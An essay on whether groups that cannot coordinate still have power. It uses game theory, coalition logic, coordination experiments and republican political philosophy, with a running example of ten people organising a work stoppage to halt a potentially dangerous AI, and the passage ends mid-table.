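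The carriage is at position 0. If both robots know this, robot 1 discards waiting, robot 2 discards pushing, and they succeed. Now suppose robot 1 believes that the carriage is at position 2, and robot 2 believes that it is at position 1. Robot 1 discards pushing, so it waits. Robot 2 thinks they must either both push or both wait and has no way to choose, so it keeps both actions. The carriage will not reach position 1 whatever robot 2 does.

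Two people without a plan might still get lucky in the matching game, but the robots are certain to fail. They have a winning joint action, and each correctly believes that they do. Robot 1 even believes that they are jointly able, because at position 2 it would wait and could rely on robot 2 to push.

Liu and colleagues prove that a group can be jointly able even if some members hold false beliefs. It is enough that, at some stage of the elimination, one member has a strategy that is sure to succeed and is right about which of her strategies are sure to succeed. The other members may then be wrong about everything else.

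### Scattered evidence about an AI

Suppose an AI is dangerous only if it has access to its company's payment system and somebody has switched off its monitoring. Both are true. Ann knows about the access and Ben knows about the monitoring. The other eight people in the stoppage example know neither. All ten want to stop the AI if it is dangerous and keep it running if it is not, and they have already agreed on a date for a stoppage. The threshold is six.

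In coalition logic, the eight people who know nothing can force the AI to stop, and they can also keep it running. But they cannot tell which they should do. "Stop if the AI is dangerous" is not a uniform strategy for anyone, including Ann and Ben, because each of them knows only one of the two relevant facts. A coalition that pools its knowledge can follow this rule if it has at least six members, including both Ann and Ben. However, neither fact is alarming by itself, so Ann and Ben may not think to mention what they know.

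Halpern and Moses distinguish between fact discovery, which turns distributed knowledge into knowledge that somebody has, and fact publication, which makes a fact common knowledge. If Ben happens to tell Ann about the monitoring, she discovers that the AI is dangerous. How widely she has to publish this depends on how much harm a failed stoppage would do. If it would do none, she can privately convince Ben and four others, and all six will stop work on the agreed date without needing to know who else is stopping.

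If people would lose their jobs after a failed stoppage, each of the six will want some assurance that the others know and will act. Private messages leave them in much the same position as the generals. An announcement at a meeting that all ten attend would work better, because they can all see that the others have heard it. The stoppage could still fail if some of them believe something false. If five of the ten have wrongly heard that the monitoring is back on, and trust that report over Ann's, only five people stop work and the AI keeps running.

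## What if members disagree or would not keep an agreement?

Ten people who know the same facts about an AI may still want different things. Hawke's assumption of solidarity excludes this, and JAADL also tests a group against a single goal that all its members share. Coalition logic doesn't represent what people want, so ⟨⟨People⟩⟩stop is true even if nine of the ten people in the stoppage example want the AI to keep running.

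The AI will stop only if at least k of the n people want it to, so any n − k + 1 people can block the stoppage. When the threshold is six, five of the ten can block it. With a million people and a threshold of 900,000, it takes 100,001, or just over a tenth of the group.

The opponents also have the easier task. Supporters have to settle on a date, but an opponent only has to pick none, which is never the wrong choice, whatever the others do. Opponents don't need to communicate or know that the others exist. People who don't care either way, and so do nothing, have the same effect. If exactly six of the ten want the AI to stop, the stoppage can fail because one of them forgets the date.

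### Three options and no stable majority

With more than two options, a group may be able to force each of them and still have no settled view about which it wants. Suppose the ten people can shut the AI down for good, pause it for a year or leave it running, and any six of them acting together can force any of the three. They rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
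|---|---|---|---|
| **Four people** | shut down | pause | keep running |
| **Three people** | pause | keep running | shut down |
| **Three others** | keep running | shut down | pause |

(The people in the last row may think that a pause has most of the costs of a shutdown and few of its benefits.)

Seven people prefer a shutdown to a pause, and seven prefer a pause to leaving the AI running, but six prefer leaving it running to a shutdown. Whatever the group decides, at least six people would prefer something else and have the power to force it. If seven people agree on a shutdown, the three whose first choice is to keep the AI running can leave the agreement and join the three who want a pause. Those six all prefer keeping the AI running to a shutdown, so they can keep it running. The four who wanted a shutdown can then offer the pause supporters a pause, and so on. The Marquis de Condorcet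 described such cycles in 1785.

A fixed voting procedure ends the cycle, but it gives power to whoever designs it. Suppose the group votes between two options, then between the winner and the third. If everyone votes for what they prefer, the option that enters last always wins. Not every disagreement produces a cycle. If nobody ranked the pause last, some option would win or tie against each of the others. But in coalition logic, six people can force any of the three options whether or not there is a cycle.

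### Two games that look alike

Now suppose everybody wants the AI to stop, but stopping work is costly. Ann and Ben each decide whether to join a stoppage. The numbers show how good each result is for Ann, then for Ben.

| | Ben joins | Ben refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann joins** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ann refuses** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs from *Multi-agent coordination via communication partitions* (Lee, Abate and Wooldridge, 2025). Ann does better by refusing, whatever Ben does. She gets 4 instead of 3 if he joins, and 1 instead of 0 if he refuses. Ben is in the same position. If both follow their own interests, both refuse and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had joined.

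Replacing each 4 with a 2 turns the table into an assurance game:

| | Ben joins | Ben refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann joins** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Ann refuses** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ann now does best by joining if Ben joins and by refusing if he refuses. There are two equilibria, meaning combinations in which neither person gains by changing only their own action: both join, or both refuse. Economists also call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each be tempted to chase a rabbit instead.

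In coalition logic, Ann and Ben have the same power in both games, because they can force a joint stoppage in either. But talking helps them much more in the assurance game. If Ann says she will join and Ben believes her, he will join, and it is then in her interest to join too. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, call such a message self-committing. In the prisoner's dilemma, if Ben believes Ann and joins, she can get 4 by refusing, so her promise gives him no reason to trust her. Even if he did, he would also do better by refusing.

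The game theorist Robert Aumann doubted that talk is enough even in an assurance game. If Ann intends to refuse, she still wants Ben to join, because she then gets 2 rather than 1. She would say "I'll join" whatever she intended, so Ben may learn nothing from it. Talk therefore offers no guarantee, but Ann has only a weak motive to deceive Ben, because if she can persuade him to join, she does better by joining too.

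Experiments partly support the distinction between the two games. Agranov's *Communication in Games* surveys studies that compare participants who could exchange messages before playing with participants who could not. In stag hunts, talk was very effective when both players gained equally from the better equilibrium, and much less so when only one of them gained. But talk also increased cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas and in larger games of the same kind, where simple theory predicts no effect. It worked best face to face, and had little or no effect when participants could only announce what they intended to do. Participants evidently cared about something besides the money, and were more likely to act on it after a real conversation.

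### The chance of being decisive

In a large group, each person also has to consider whether joining will make any difference. Suppose the date is settled. Taking part costs each person c, and if the AI stops, everyone gains b whether or not they took part. One more participant changes the result only if exactly k − 1 others take part. A self-interested person therefore joins only if:

> b × P(exactly k − 1 others take part) > c

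Suppose there are 101 people, the threshold is 51, and each of the others takes part with probability one half. The chance that exactly 50 of the other 100 take part is about 8 per cent, so b has to be about 13 times c. With 1,000,001 people and a bare majority as the threshold, the chance is about 0.08 per cent, and b has to be about 1,250 times c. For a bare majority, the chance is roughly √(2/(πN)), where N is the number of other people, so multiplying the group by 10,000 divides the chance by about 100.

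Assuming a probability of one half strongly favours joining. If each of the million others takes part with probability 51 per cent instead, about 510,000 will, and the chance that exactly 500,000 will is around 1 in 10^90. The same change hardly matters in the group of 101. But people seldom know the probability so precisely. Someone who considers every number of participants from zero to a million equally likely has a 1 in 1,000,001 chance of being decisive.

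The threshold determines which kind of problem people face. If the stoppage requires everybody, each person is decisive when all the others join, so each does better to join whenever b is greater than c. This is an assurance game, but any one person can block the stoppage. If the stoppage requires only six people out of ten and all ten join, nobody is decisive, and each would do better to stay at work. A stoppage by exactly six is an equilibrium, since each of the six is decisive, but the ten then have to settle which six stop work and which four benefit while staying at work.

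A member with moral motives, who cares about everybody's benefit as much as her own, compares c with the total gain multiplied by her chance of being decisive. In a group of 1,000,001, a 0.08 per cent chance makes her participation worth about 800 times b. If the chance is only 1 in 1,000,001, her participation is still worth b. A larger group makes her less likely to be decisive, but it also contains more people who would benefit, which can make up for the smaller chance.

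Other people feel that they ought to take part, or would feel guilty about letting the others down. These feelings do not depend on how likely one person is to decide the outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma above, refusing when the other person joins is worth 4 and joining is worth 3. If guilt reduces the 4 to less than 3, each person wants to join as long as the other does, and the game becomes an assurance game. This may be why face-to-face promises work so well in experiments. But someone who thinks the AI is saving lives may refuse on principle to join a stoppage.

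### How slight uncertainty can settle the outcome

Free riding disappears if only participants share in the gains, as when the people who win a dispute divide the settlement among themselves. There may still be two equilibria, one in which everyone joins and one in which nobody does. The theory of global games, which Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced in 1993, shows how a little uncertainty can leave only one of them.

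*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) uses such a model to study coups. The model also fits a stoppage by a very large workforce on an agreed date. Workers who join gain b if the stoppage succeeds and lose 1 if it fails, while those who stay at work neither gain nor lose. The stoppage succeeds if the share of workers who join is at least r. Nobody knows r exactly, but each worker has a private estimate that is slightly off. The AI may be so fragile that it would stop even if nobody joined, or so robust that even a full stoppage would fail.

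1. A worker whose estimate is low enough is sure that the stoppage will succeed whatever the others do, so she joins. A worker whose estimate is high enough is sure that it will fail, so she stays at work.
2. A worker with a slightly higher estimate than the most confident ones knows that many others probably have estimates low enough to make them join. She therefore joins too, which gives workers with still higher estimates a reason to join. The same reasoning spreads down from the pessimists, until the two meet at a single cutoff.
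3. A worker exactly at the cutoff doesn't know whether most people's estimates are higher or lower than her own. If the estimates are very accurate, she should consider every share of participants from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. Her chance of success is then 1 − r.
4. At the cutoff, joining and staying at work are equally good, so (1 − r)b = r. The highest share at which people join is therefore r = b/(1 + b).

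If success is worth 3, for example, the cutoff is 75 per cent. Almost everyone joins when the stoppage requires 70 per cent of the workers, but almost nobody does when it requires 80 per cent, even though they would all gain if they all joined. In coalition logic, the workers can force the stoppage in both cases.

Treating this as a forecast would be unwise. Baker and colleagues mention some laboratory tests that gave the theory only limited support, and others in which models of people who reason only a few steps ahead often did better. The argument also assumes that people know which date to use. Uncertainty about the required share would not help them choose between five equally good dates.

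### What large groups do in the laboratory

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published the best-known experiment on this problem in 1990. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes it in detail. Students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose a number from 1 to 7 without communicating. Choosing a higher number cost more, but everyone's earnings also rose with the lowest number chosen in the group. Each student earned $1.30 if they all chose 7 and $0.70 if they all chose 1. Anybody who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10. This is an assurance game with many players, and it resembles a stoppage that requires everyone to take part.

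If everyone in a group chose 7, nobody could gain by choosing a lower number. Yet by the tenth round 72 per cent of the participants were choosing 1, and the lowest choice was 1 in all seven groups after the third round. The participants understood the game. When the experimenters removed the cost of choosing a high number, 84 per cent chose 7 immediately, and 96 per cent did so by the fifth round. Choices collapsed again when the experimenters restored the cost.

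Larger groups probably do worse because each player has to rely on more people. Someone who thinks each other player is 95 per cent likely to choose 7 can be fairly confident of one partner, but in a group of 15, the chance that all 14 others will choose 7 is only 49 per cent. Pairs who kept the same partner did much better, and 12 of the 14 pairs settled on 7.

Blume and Ortmann repeated the experiment with groups of nine. In some sessions, everyone could announce a number before each of the eight rounds, and the whole group saw how many people had announced each one. About 80 per cent of participants chose 7 in the first round, with or without messages. By the end, most participants were choosing 7 in six of the eight sessions with messages and in none of the four without. Messages seem to have kept a few cautious choices from leading everyone else to choose lower numbers. But one low choice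 hurts the whole group in this game, so a majority choosing 7 is a generous test. Only one of the eight groups with messages earned the maximum in every round, and another fell to 1.

Groups can also succeed by starting small. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber (2006) had two people play first and then added others, usually one at a time, until there were twelve.

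| How the group of twelve formed | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve began together | 5 | The lowest choice fell to 1 in every group. |
| It grew, and newcomers did not know the earlier results | 3 | The lowest choice fell to 1 in every group. |
| It grew, and newcomers saw the earlier results | 9 | Five groups kept the lowest choice at 3 or more for at least two rounds at full size. In three of these, everyone chose 7. |

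The newcomers needed to know how the group had behaved, and the others needed to know that the newcomers knew. Even then, growth often failed. One group habitually lowered its choices by one whenever somebody joined, and some members began to do so in advance. In a related experiment, Weber let one participant in each of four groups decide how fast the group should grow. All four expanded too quickly at first, but two started again more slowly and succeeded.

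Twelve people is still a small group. *Ten Isn't Large!*, a study of a simulated bank run, found that when the more rewarding choice was risky enough, the behaviour of groups of ten did not predict that of larger groups. However, *Group size as selection device* models political protests in which people are unsure how many others there are, and finds that expecting a larger group can embolden them. In Van Huyck's game, each new player is another person who might ruin the result, but a protest that can succeed without everybody may gain more than it loses from having more people.

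### What makes a promise binding

When everyone would like to keep an agreement, messages and shared experience help people trust each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person would rather break the agreement, so they need a binding commitment, which is a promise that its maker cannot break or cannot gain by breaking.

A law can give people a reason to join by punishing those who refuse. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a fine worth slightly more than 1 makes joining the better choice whatever the other person does. Ann and Ben could get the same result without a law by each leaving a deposit with someone they trust, who returns it only to those who join. Both methods need someone to check who joined and enforce the penalty. A group that cannot organise a stoppage may also be unable to set up a court to do this.

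The penalty or reward can be small if the problem is one of assurance. In *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, Heijmans (2023) uses the theory of global games to study payments to everyone who takes part. Each payment makes one person more willing to join, which encourages the others, which encourages the first person further. Suppose ten people face a threshold of six, taking part costs 4, and success is worth 6 to each participant. A person at the cutoff between joining and staying out considers every number of other participants from zero to nine equally likely, so she has an even chance of success if she joins. On average she gains 3 and pays 4. By Heijmans's formula, a payment of just over 1 to each participant is enough, whereas it would take at least 4 to persuade someone who expected the others to stay away. A tax of the same size on people who don't take part has the same effect.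 But everyone has to know about the payments and know that the others know.

A conditional pledge protects people from joining a stoppage that fails. Each person promises to stop work on a named date, but the promise takes effect only if at least six people sign. If the pledge is enforceable once it takes effect, no signer will stop work with too few others, and signers don't have to choose between dates. People may still be tempted to let others sign, because anyone who expects six others to sign can stay at work and still benefit from the stoppage. Requiring all ten people to sign removes that temptation but gives each of them a veto.

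The pledge has to be binding once it takes effect. Sherstyuk, Karmanskaya and Teslia (2016) studied a version of Van Huyck's game in which people competed for places by proposing how high a number they would choose. If they had to keep to their proposals, the only equilibrium was the best one for the group. If they could change their minds afterwards, there were also equilibria in which the proposals meant nothing.

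People who will meet again can sometimes do without an enforcer. Suppose Ann and Ben play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each joins until the other refuses, and then always refuses. By refusing, Ann gets 4 instead of 3 once, but only 1 in every later round. She does at least as well by continuing to join if, after each round, there is at least a one-in-three chance of another. Joining is then an equilibrium, but so is always refusing. This makes the repeated game something like an assurance game, so it makes sense that talk helps. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes an experiment in which participants who could talk cooperated more and were more confident, though still not certain, that the other would cooperate. Repetition is less useful for a stoppage meant to shut an AI down for good, because there is no later round in which to punish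 people who stayed at work. Colleagues may be able to punish each other in other dealings, but most strangers on different continents have no other dealings.

### When less talk works better

People who all want to coordinate may still disagree about how. Suppose Ann and Ben want to stop work on the same date, but Ann prefers one date and Ben another. Game theorists call this a battle of the sexes. In a 1989 experiment that Agranov describes, pairs coordinated 48 per cent of the time without messages, 55 per cent when both could announce their intentions, and 95 per cent when only one could. If both speak at once, each can announce their own favourite, but if only one speaks, the other can go along with it.

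The speaker may take advantage of this. In another experiment, a group of three needed one member to do a costly task that benefited everyone, and one member could send a message beforehand. Most senders said they would not volunteer. Someone else usually did, and the sender kept the whole gain from better coordination.

Lee and colleagues show that in congestion games, letting people talk only within subgroups can work better than either silence or a conversation among everyone. In these games, people choose between identical resources and want to share with as few others as possible. If three drivers choose between two identical roads, for example, the best result is for two to take one road and the third to take the other.

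- If nobody can talk and each chooses at random, all three end up on the same road a quarter of the time.
- If all three can talk, any good plan gives one of them an empty road. The other two envy that driver, and they may never agree on who it should be.
- If only two can talk, they agree to take different roads. Neither envies the other, because the third driver is equally likely to join either of them. Whatever the third driver does, the result is as good as possible.

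More generally, the best result is certain if the size of each subgroup is a multiple of the number of resources, except for at most one smaller leftover group. The deadlock in the larger conversation depends on assuming that people accept only plans that treat them equally and give everyone a definite action. Three drivers willing to toss a coin for the empty road could avoid the deadlock.

The theorem does not extend to choosing a date in the stoppage example, where everyone needs to choose the same date and subgroups that talk separately may settle on different ones. Separate conversations might still help the strikers if they later had to split evenly between two equally unpleasant picket lines.

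## Is an ability that a group cannot organise itself to use still a power?

The ten people in the stoppage example may be unable to agree on a date or trust each other to keep to it, but some combination of their actions would stop the AI. Philosophers disagree about whether people in this position have any power, though they usually discuss subjects and rulers.

### Force on the side of the governed

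Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, is surprised at how easily a few people govern many. "Force is always on the side of the governed", he writes, so rulers have nothing to support them but opinion. He chiefly means the belief that the government is useful and has a right to rule. Even a Roman emperor who drove his subjects like animals had to win over his own guards.

Hume's essay also suggests why subjects might keep obeying after they lose that belief. A tyrant's own bodily strength does not reach far, so the rest of his power must come from each subject's own opinion or from "the presumed opinion of others". A subject who hates the tyrant may obey because he assumes that his neighbours would not support him if he resisted, while they assume the same about him.

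Two centuries earlier, La Boétie had argued in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* that a tyrant has only the power that people give him. "Be resolute to serve no more, and you are at once free", he tells them. He says they don't have to push the tyrant over, because without their support he will fall like a colossus whose pedestal has gone.

La Boétie's advice works only if enough people follow it together, since one person who stops serving just gets punished. He argues that so many continue to serve because they gain from the tyranny. Five or six favourites profit directly from the tyrant, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand under those, until millions have some stake in his rule. He thinks almost as many people gain from the tyranny as would welcome liberty. So there may be enough subjects to bring the tyrant down, but they may not all want to.

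### Does every crowd dominate everyone?

The modern dispute began with the republican theory of freedom, named after the Roman republic. According to this theory, a person is unfree if somebody else has an uncontrolled power to interfere in her choices, whether or not they use it. Republicans call such power domination. The slave of a kind master is unfree because he does as he likes only with the master's permission. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, compares the master to an employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions but lets her speak.

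The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes an objection that Keith Dowding called the coalition problem. Whatever a person wants to do, some set of other people could stop her by acting together. For example, the students in a lecture hall could drive out their professor if they all rose at once. If this possibility is enough for domination, everybody is always unfree, and there is no point in complaining about it.

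Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, turns the problem into a dilemma. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is free only if nobody has an uncontrolled ability to interfere in her choices. Other people's goodwill does not count as control.
2. A state that can protect people from each other can also interfere with any of them, so something outside the state must control it.
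3. Ultimately, only the people can do this, through their readiness to vote, protest and, if necessary, revolt.
4. The people are not an organised body with a will of its own. If they have this ability, they have it because they could coordinate.
5. If being able to coordinate is enough, then many other sets of people have the ability to interfere with any given individual.
6. If it is not enough, the people cannot control the state. Either way, someone dominates everybody.

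Simpson supports the fifth step with a story about three masters and a slave. Any two masters can overpower the slave, but one alone cannot. In the first version, one master wants to attack and the other two refuse to join her. The slave is clearly at the mercy of those two, since either could change her mind. In the second version, all three are kind. Simpson argues that the slave is still unfree, because he would still have reason to flatter them and only their goodwill protects him.

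Simpson makes the same point about a Dalit, a member of the castes that others once called untouchable, who defies caste rules by drawing water from a village well. The Dalit could fight off one attacker but not several. According to Simpson, even if all the villagers have come to reject caste, a republican must say that they still dominate him, since only their own convictions stop them from attacking.

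Republicans could reply that domination is a relation between two wills, so a crowd without a will of its own cannot dominate anyone. Niko Kolodny proposed a test that supports this reply, though he did not endorse it. The test is whether interference would happen if one agent wanted to interfere and everyone else's will stayed the same. None of the three kind masters passes this test. But no single citizen passes it with respect to the government either, so a republican who relies on it must deny the people's power over the government as well as the crowd's power.

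### What is a joint intention?

Simpson therefore adds a second test, which he calls "Can Do Together". He supposes that every member of a group wants to interfere by coordinating, holds fixed the will of everyone outside it, and asks whether the group would succeed. He recognises that he must first ask whether the members could coordinate, by which he means adopt a joint intention and reason as a team. For example, when one person climbs a ladder and another holds it steady, both intend that the two of them get the job done, and each does part of it.

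Philosophers disagree about what such an intention consists of. John Searle thinks it is a special attitude of the form "we intend", which a person can have even if she is mistaken about the others. For Michael Bratman, each person must intend that they act together, partly because the other intends it too, and their detailed plans must fit together. Two people do not yet share a plan to paint a house if one wants to paint it all red and the other all blue. Margaret Gilbert requires a joint commitment, which people create by openly expressing their readiness to act and which none of them can cancel alone. Ten isolated people could therefore all have the attitude Searle describes, but they would have to communicate before they could make the commitment Gilbert requires.

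A joint intention to stop the AI may still leave the date open. If so, the members' plans do not yet fit together in Bratman's sense. Simpson's test assumes that the members act "by coordinating", but in the stoppage example they may be unable to coordinate.

Simpson's examples are easier cases because the people in them can probably coordinate. In one, holidaymakers on a beach see a swimmer in trouble, and somebody shouts, "Can we save him?" They could form a human chain, and Simpson says it would be wrong to answer no just because they have not formed it yet. In the other, a president, a defence minister and a general can launch a nuclear strike by turning three keys at the same moment. Simpson is right that this power belongs to the group and not to any one of them. But the people on the beach can hear each other, and the three officials presumably have a launch procedure, so the examples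 show that a group can have a power before it acts together, but not that it can have one without any means of coordinating.

### What an unorganised crowd lacks

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, accept most of Simpson's argument but reject his assumption about potential teams. A woman jogs through a park every evening. Any two people who live nearby could successfully attack her, but none could do so alone. Suppose two of them would like to, and each would be willing to act with a partner. Lovett and Pettit argue that these two still cannot attack her unless two further conditions hold:

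- Awareness: it is common knowledge between them that both want to attack.
- Strategy: they share an obvious plan, such as a time and a place on her route, or at least an obvious way to get together and make one.

In a healthy society, a would-be mugger cannot easily find a partner, because asking around would expose him. Lovett and Pettit call two people a capable team if they would meet both conditions should they come to want an attack. Such a team dominates the jogger even if neither member wants to hurt her. A pair that would not meet both conditions is only a potential team and does not dominate her.

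Strangers drinking coffee in a café could throw out a new customer if they all wanted to, but normally none of them expects the others to help. In the American South in the early twentieth century, the white customers of a café might all know that if one of them told a Black customer to leave, the rest would back him up. Customers who knew this had the power to eject him, whether or not they used it.

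This reply has a drawback in the case of the three masters. If they have never discussed attacking the slave, they may lack the ability to attack him, but they might need only a minute to gain it. Lovett and Pettit admit that the slave may then have good reason to fear them, but they say his fear responds to the probability that the masters will become able to attack, not to an ability they already have. The distinction is consistent, but it treats a group that has a plan very differently from one that could make a plan almost at once.

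In his 2026 paper, Pettit adds that an agent who does not know he has the means to interfere has no power of interference. If this is also true of groups, subjects who do not realise how much their ruler depends on them have no power over him. In that case, La Boétie's readers did not already have this power, but he might have helped to give it to them if enough of them read him and knew that the others had read him too.

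Other philosophers question whether power over someone is always domination. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, defends Dorothea Gädeke's view that domination must rest on a lasting social inequality. On this view, a mugger who happens to find you alone does not dominate you if anyone who came along would stop him. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, replies that Gädeke is really describing social hierarchy. He thinks republicans have confused hierarchy with a different concern, protection from invasion. Either view could spare republicans from saying that every crowd dominates everyone, but neither settles whether an unorganised crowd has a power.

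### Can a people have power if a mob does not?

Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, define a group's ability to frustrate someone's choice by two conditions. First, the person would give way if the members carried out some joint action. Second, if every member wanted this result and cared about it enough, each would do their part.

They illustrate the second condition with a game in which two people can prevent a third from doing something, but only if both contribute. If success is worth 3 to each of them and contributing costs 1, Ann and Ben are in an assurance game:

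| | Ben contributes | Ben does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 0 |
| **Ann does nothing** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

In one equilibrium, Ann and Ben both contribute whenever success is worth at least as much to each of them as it costs. In another, neither ever contributes, even if success is worth 300 to each. Ingham and Lovett conclude that Ann and Ben have the ability in the first equilibrium but not in the second.

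Coalition logic and Hawke's logic do not distinguish between the two equilibria, because the actions and outcomes are the same. Ingham and Lovett's condition also depends on what people expect of each other when taking part requires a sacrifice.

A group that cannot organise itself to use an ability does not necessarily dominate anyone by having it. Ingham and Lovett ask whether other people would behave differently if it became common knowledge that the group's members were not inclined to use the ability. People would not change their behaviour if, for example, only somebody willing to spend years in prison would use it. But if they would, because they currently have to flatter or avoid the members, the ability is a source of domination.

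They then describe two versions of the Dalit's village. In the first, everyone believes that everyone else rejects caste. Even if all the villagers secretly came to support it, each would expect no help from the others, so they lack the ability to attack together. In the second, people know that villagers usually enforce caste rules. These particular villagers happen to reject the rules, but if they changed their minds, they would expect support. They therefore have the ability to attack together, and they dominate the Dalit.

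The same definition can give a people power over its government. Elections, courts and campaigning organisations give citizens ways to act together, and a tradition of protest leads each of them to expect others to join in. Lovett and Pettit add that memories of successful resistance provide a blueprint for the next attempt. None of this would help someone gather a crowd against a random neighbour, and it might turn people against whoever tried. The definition can therefore consistently deny power to a mob and grant it to a people, provided that the people have means of acting together that the mob lacks.

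On this defence of republican freedom, a ruler's subjects have much less power than La Boétie claimed. Ingham and Lovett accept that the people of traditional European monarchies might have controlled their officials by threatening revolution. But without ways to coordinate, the people normally lacked the ability to do so.

The defence is also weaker for unpopular minorities than for a random neighbour. Organisations that can resist a government may also be able to turn on a minority, if enough of their members share a prejudice and know that they share it. Lovett and Pettit rely on democratic norms to prevent this, so they have not shown that popular power is always harmless. In the first version of the village, the Dalit is safe because the villagers trust each other's convictions. Simpson therefore still seems partly right that freedom depends on other people's virtue as well as on institutions.

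Ingham and Lovett's definition may also not settle whether a group that has never tried to act has a power. Suppose ten strangers have never discussed a stoppage. They may have no settled expectations about each other, so nothing determines which equilibrium they are in. If they all cared enough, what they did might depend on who spoke first or what they had read that morning.

### Wanting, trying and getting organised

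Alvin Goldman linked power to what people want in *Toward a theory of social power* (1972). Roughly, he thought that a person has power over an issue if he would get whichever result he wanted. Someone who has the physical means to bring about a result, but would fail because he does not know how, does not meet this condition. To apply the idea to a group, we have to ask what would happen if all its members wanted the same thing. Ten people who all want to stop the AI but have five dates to choose from would probably fail, so by this test they lack the power. If there is only one date and nobody loses anything by acting, they would probably succeed without communicating.

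Dowding agrees that a group can be powerless because of a collective-action problem, even if its members have plenty of resources between them. He also warns against inferring that somebody else must be keeping them powerless. If a million consumers each lose a little from a high price, for instance, none of them may find it worthwhile to organise a campaign. The sellers benefit, but they may have done nothing to prevent one. In the same way, if ten people fail to stop an AI because they picked different dates, their failure is no evidence that the AI outwitted them. (It might have, but one would need other evidence.)

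Holly Lawford-Smith, who wrote about the feasibility of collective action in 2012, understands feasibility in terms of the chance of success if the agents try. This makes it possible to compare groups that cannot guarantee anything. It also separates two things that determine how likely a group is to interfere with somebody:

> P(they interfere) = P(they try) × P(they succeed if they try)

*Being Free, Feeling Free* (2024) describes an objection that critics of the republican view often make, that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If this likelihood is the chance that someone tries to interfere multiplied by the chance that they would succeed if they tried, the kind master hardly reduces his slave's freedom, because he is so unlikely to try. But only the second chance measures ability, and it is close to 1 for the kind master and close to 0 for two muggers who have never met.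 A republican could therefore accept that ability comes in degrees and still say that the kind master dominates his slave.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as trying. If it means that everyone picks a date today, ten isolated people have a poor chance. If it includes taking a month to find one another and meet, their chance may be excellent. Felix Pinkert (2014) makes a related distinction between what a group can do immediately and what it can do after taking steps to become able. Sometimes one person can take the first step, as when somebody on the beach shouts to the others. In other cases, many people must act together to get organised, so they have to solve a second coordination problem before the first. Time also matters, because a group that needs a month to organise cannot stop something that will happen tomorrow.

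### When each can but not all can

In the stoppage example, the group can do something that no member can do alone. G. A. Cohen described the reverse in *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983). Ten people are in a locked room with one key. Any of them can use it to leave, but only one person can ever do so. Nobody tries. Cohen says that each is free to leave, on condition that the others do not, and that together they suffer from collective unfreedom. He thought the same of workers under capitalism. Any one of them might escape wage labour by opening a small business, but there is not room for all of them to do so.

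Schmidt looks at the prisoners from a republican point of view. Each prisoner's freedom depends on what the others want, and he argues that people can dominate one another even if they have equal power.

Under Kolodny's test, which holds everyone else's will fixed, each prisoner can leave because nobody else is reaching for the key. In coalition logic, no prisoner can force his own exit, since someone else might get to the key first. All ten together can ensure that any given one of them leaves, by letting him take the key, but they cannot ensure that two leave.

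The prisoners, like Adam and Bob with their one gas mask, have no joint action that would save them all, whereas the people in the stoppage example lack only a way to choose one. Saying that both groups "cannot do it" hides this difference, so there is good reason to keep the coalition-logic sense of ability, even if it is not the only one.

### Obligations that no member shares

In *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), John Horty examines what a group ought to do. He uses STIT ("sees to it that") logic, which describes what agents bring about through their choices, and compares actions by dominance. When there are finitely many options, an agent ought to bring something about if all of its undominated actions guarantee it. The same rule applies to a group, with joint actions in place of individual ones.

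Suppose Ann and Ben each decide whether to stop work. This time the numbers show how good each result is for the world:

| | Ben stops work | Ben stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann stops work** | 10 | 0 |
| **Ann stays** | 0 | 6 |

(If only one of them leaves, perhaps the AI keeps running with nobody to check the other's mistakes.)

Stopping work together is better than every other joint action, so the pair ought to stop. But Ann does better to stop if Ben stops, and to keep working if he keeps working. The same is true of Ben. Since neither action dominates the other, neither of them has an individual obligation to stop, even though the pair has an obligation to do so.

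With ten people, five dates and a threshold of six, each person does have an obligation. If all that matters is stopping the AI, everyone ought to pick some date, because doing so is never worse than picking none and is sometimes better. But nobody is obliged to pick any particular date. All ten could meet their own obligations and still leave the group's unmet, because their choices could be spread so that no date gets six people.

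Whether this result is sensible depends on what the group is able to do, since many philosophers think that people can be obliged to do only what they can do. Horty's groups have all the joint actions that coalition logic would give them, so their obligations do not depend on having a way to choose between these actions. Someone who thinks that ability requires a way to choose would say that the ten are not yet obliged to stop the AI, although some of them may be obliged to help the group organise.

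### Three accounts of the same ten people

These positions differ mainly in what they require beyond the existence of a joint strategy.

On the first view, nothing more is needed. Coalition logic defines ability this way, and La Boétie's appeal makes most sense read this way. Simpson comes close, although he also requires that the members could coordinate. On the second view, the members also need a way to select the strategy and good reason to expect each other to follow it. Hawke, Lovett and Pettit, and Ingham and Lovett hold versions of this view, although they disagree about what the members must know and whether the burden of acting matters. On the third view, which is closest to Lawford-Smith's, the more likely a group is to succeed if it tries, the more able it is.

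The table applies all three to ten people who want to stop a passive AI and lose nothing by taking part, with a threshold of six. It assumes that everyone picks a date, and that people who cannot coordinate pick theirs at random.

| Situation | Is a joint strategy enough? | Is there also a way to select it? | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten can talk | able | able | close to certain |
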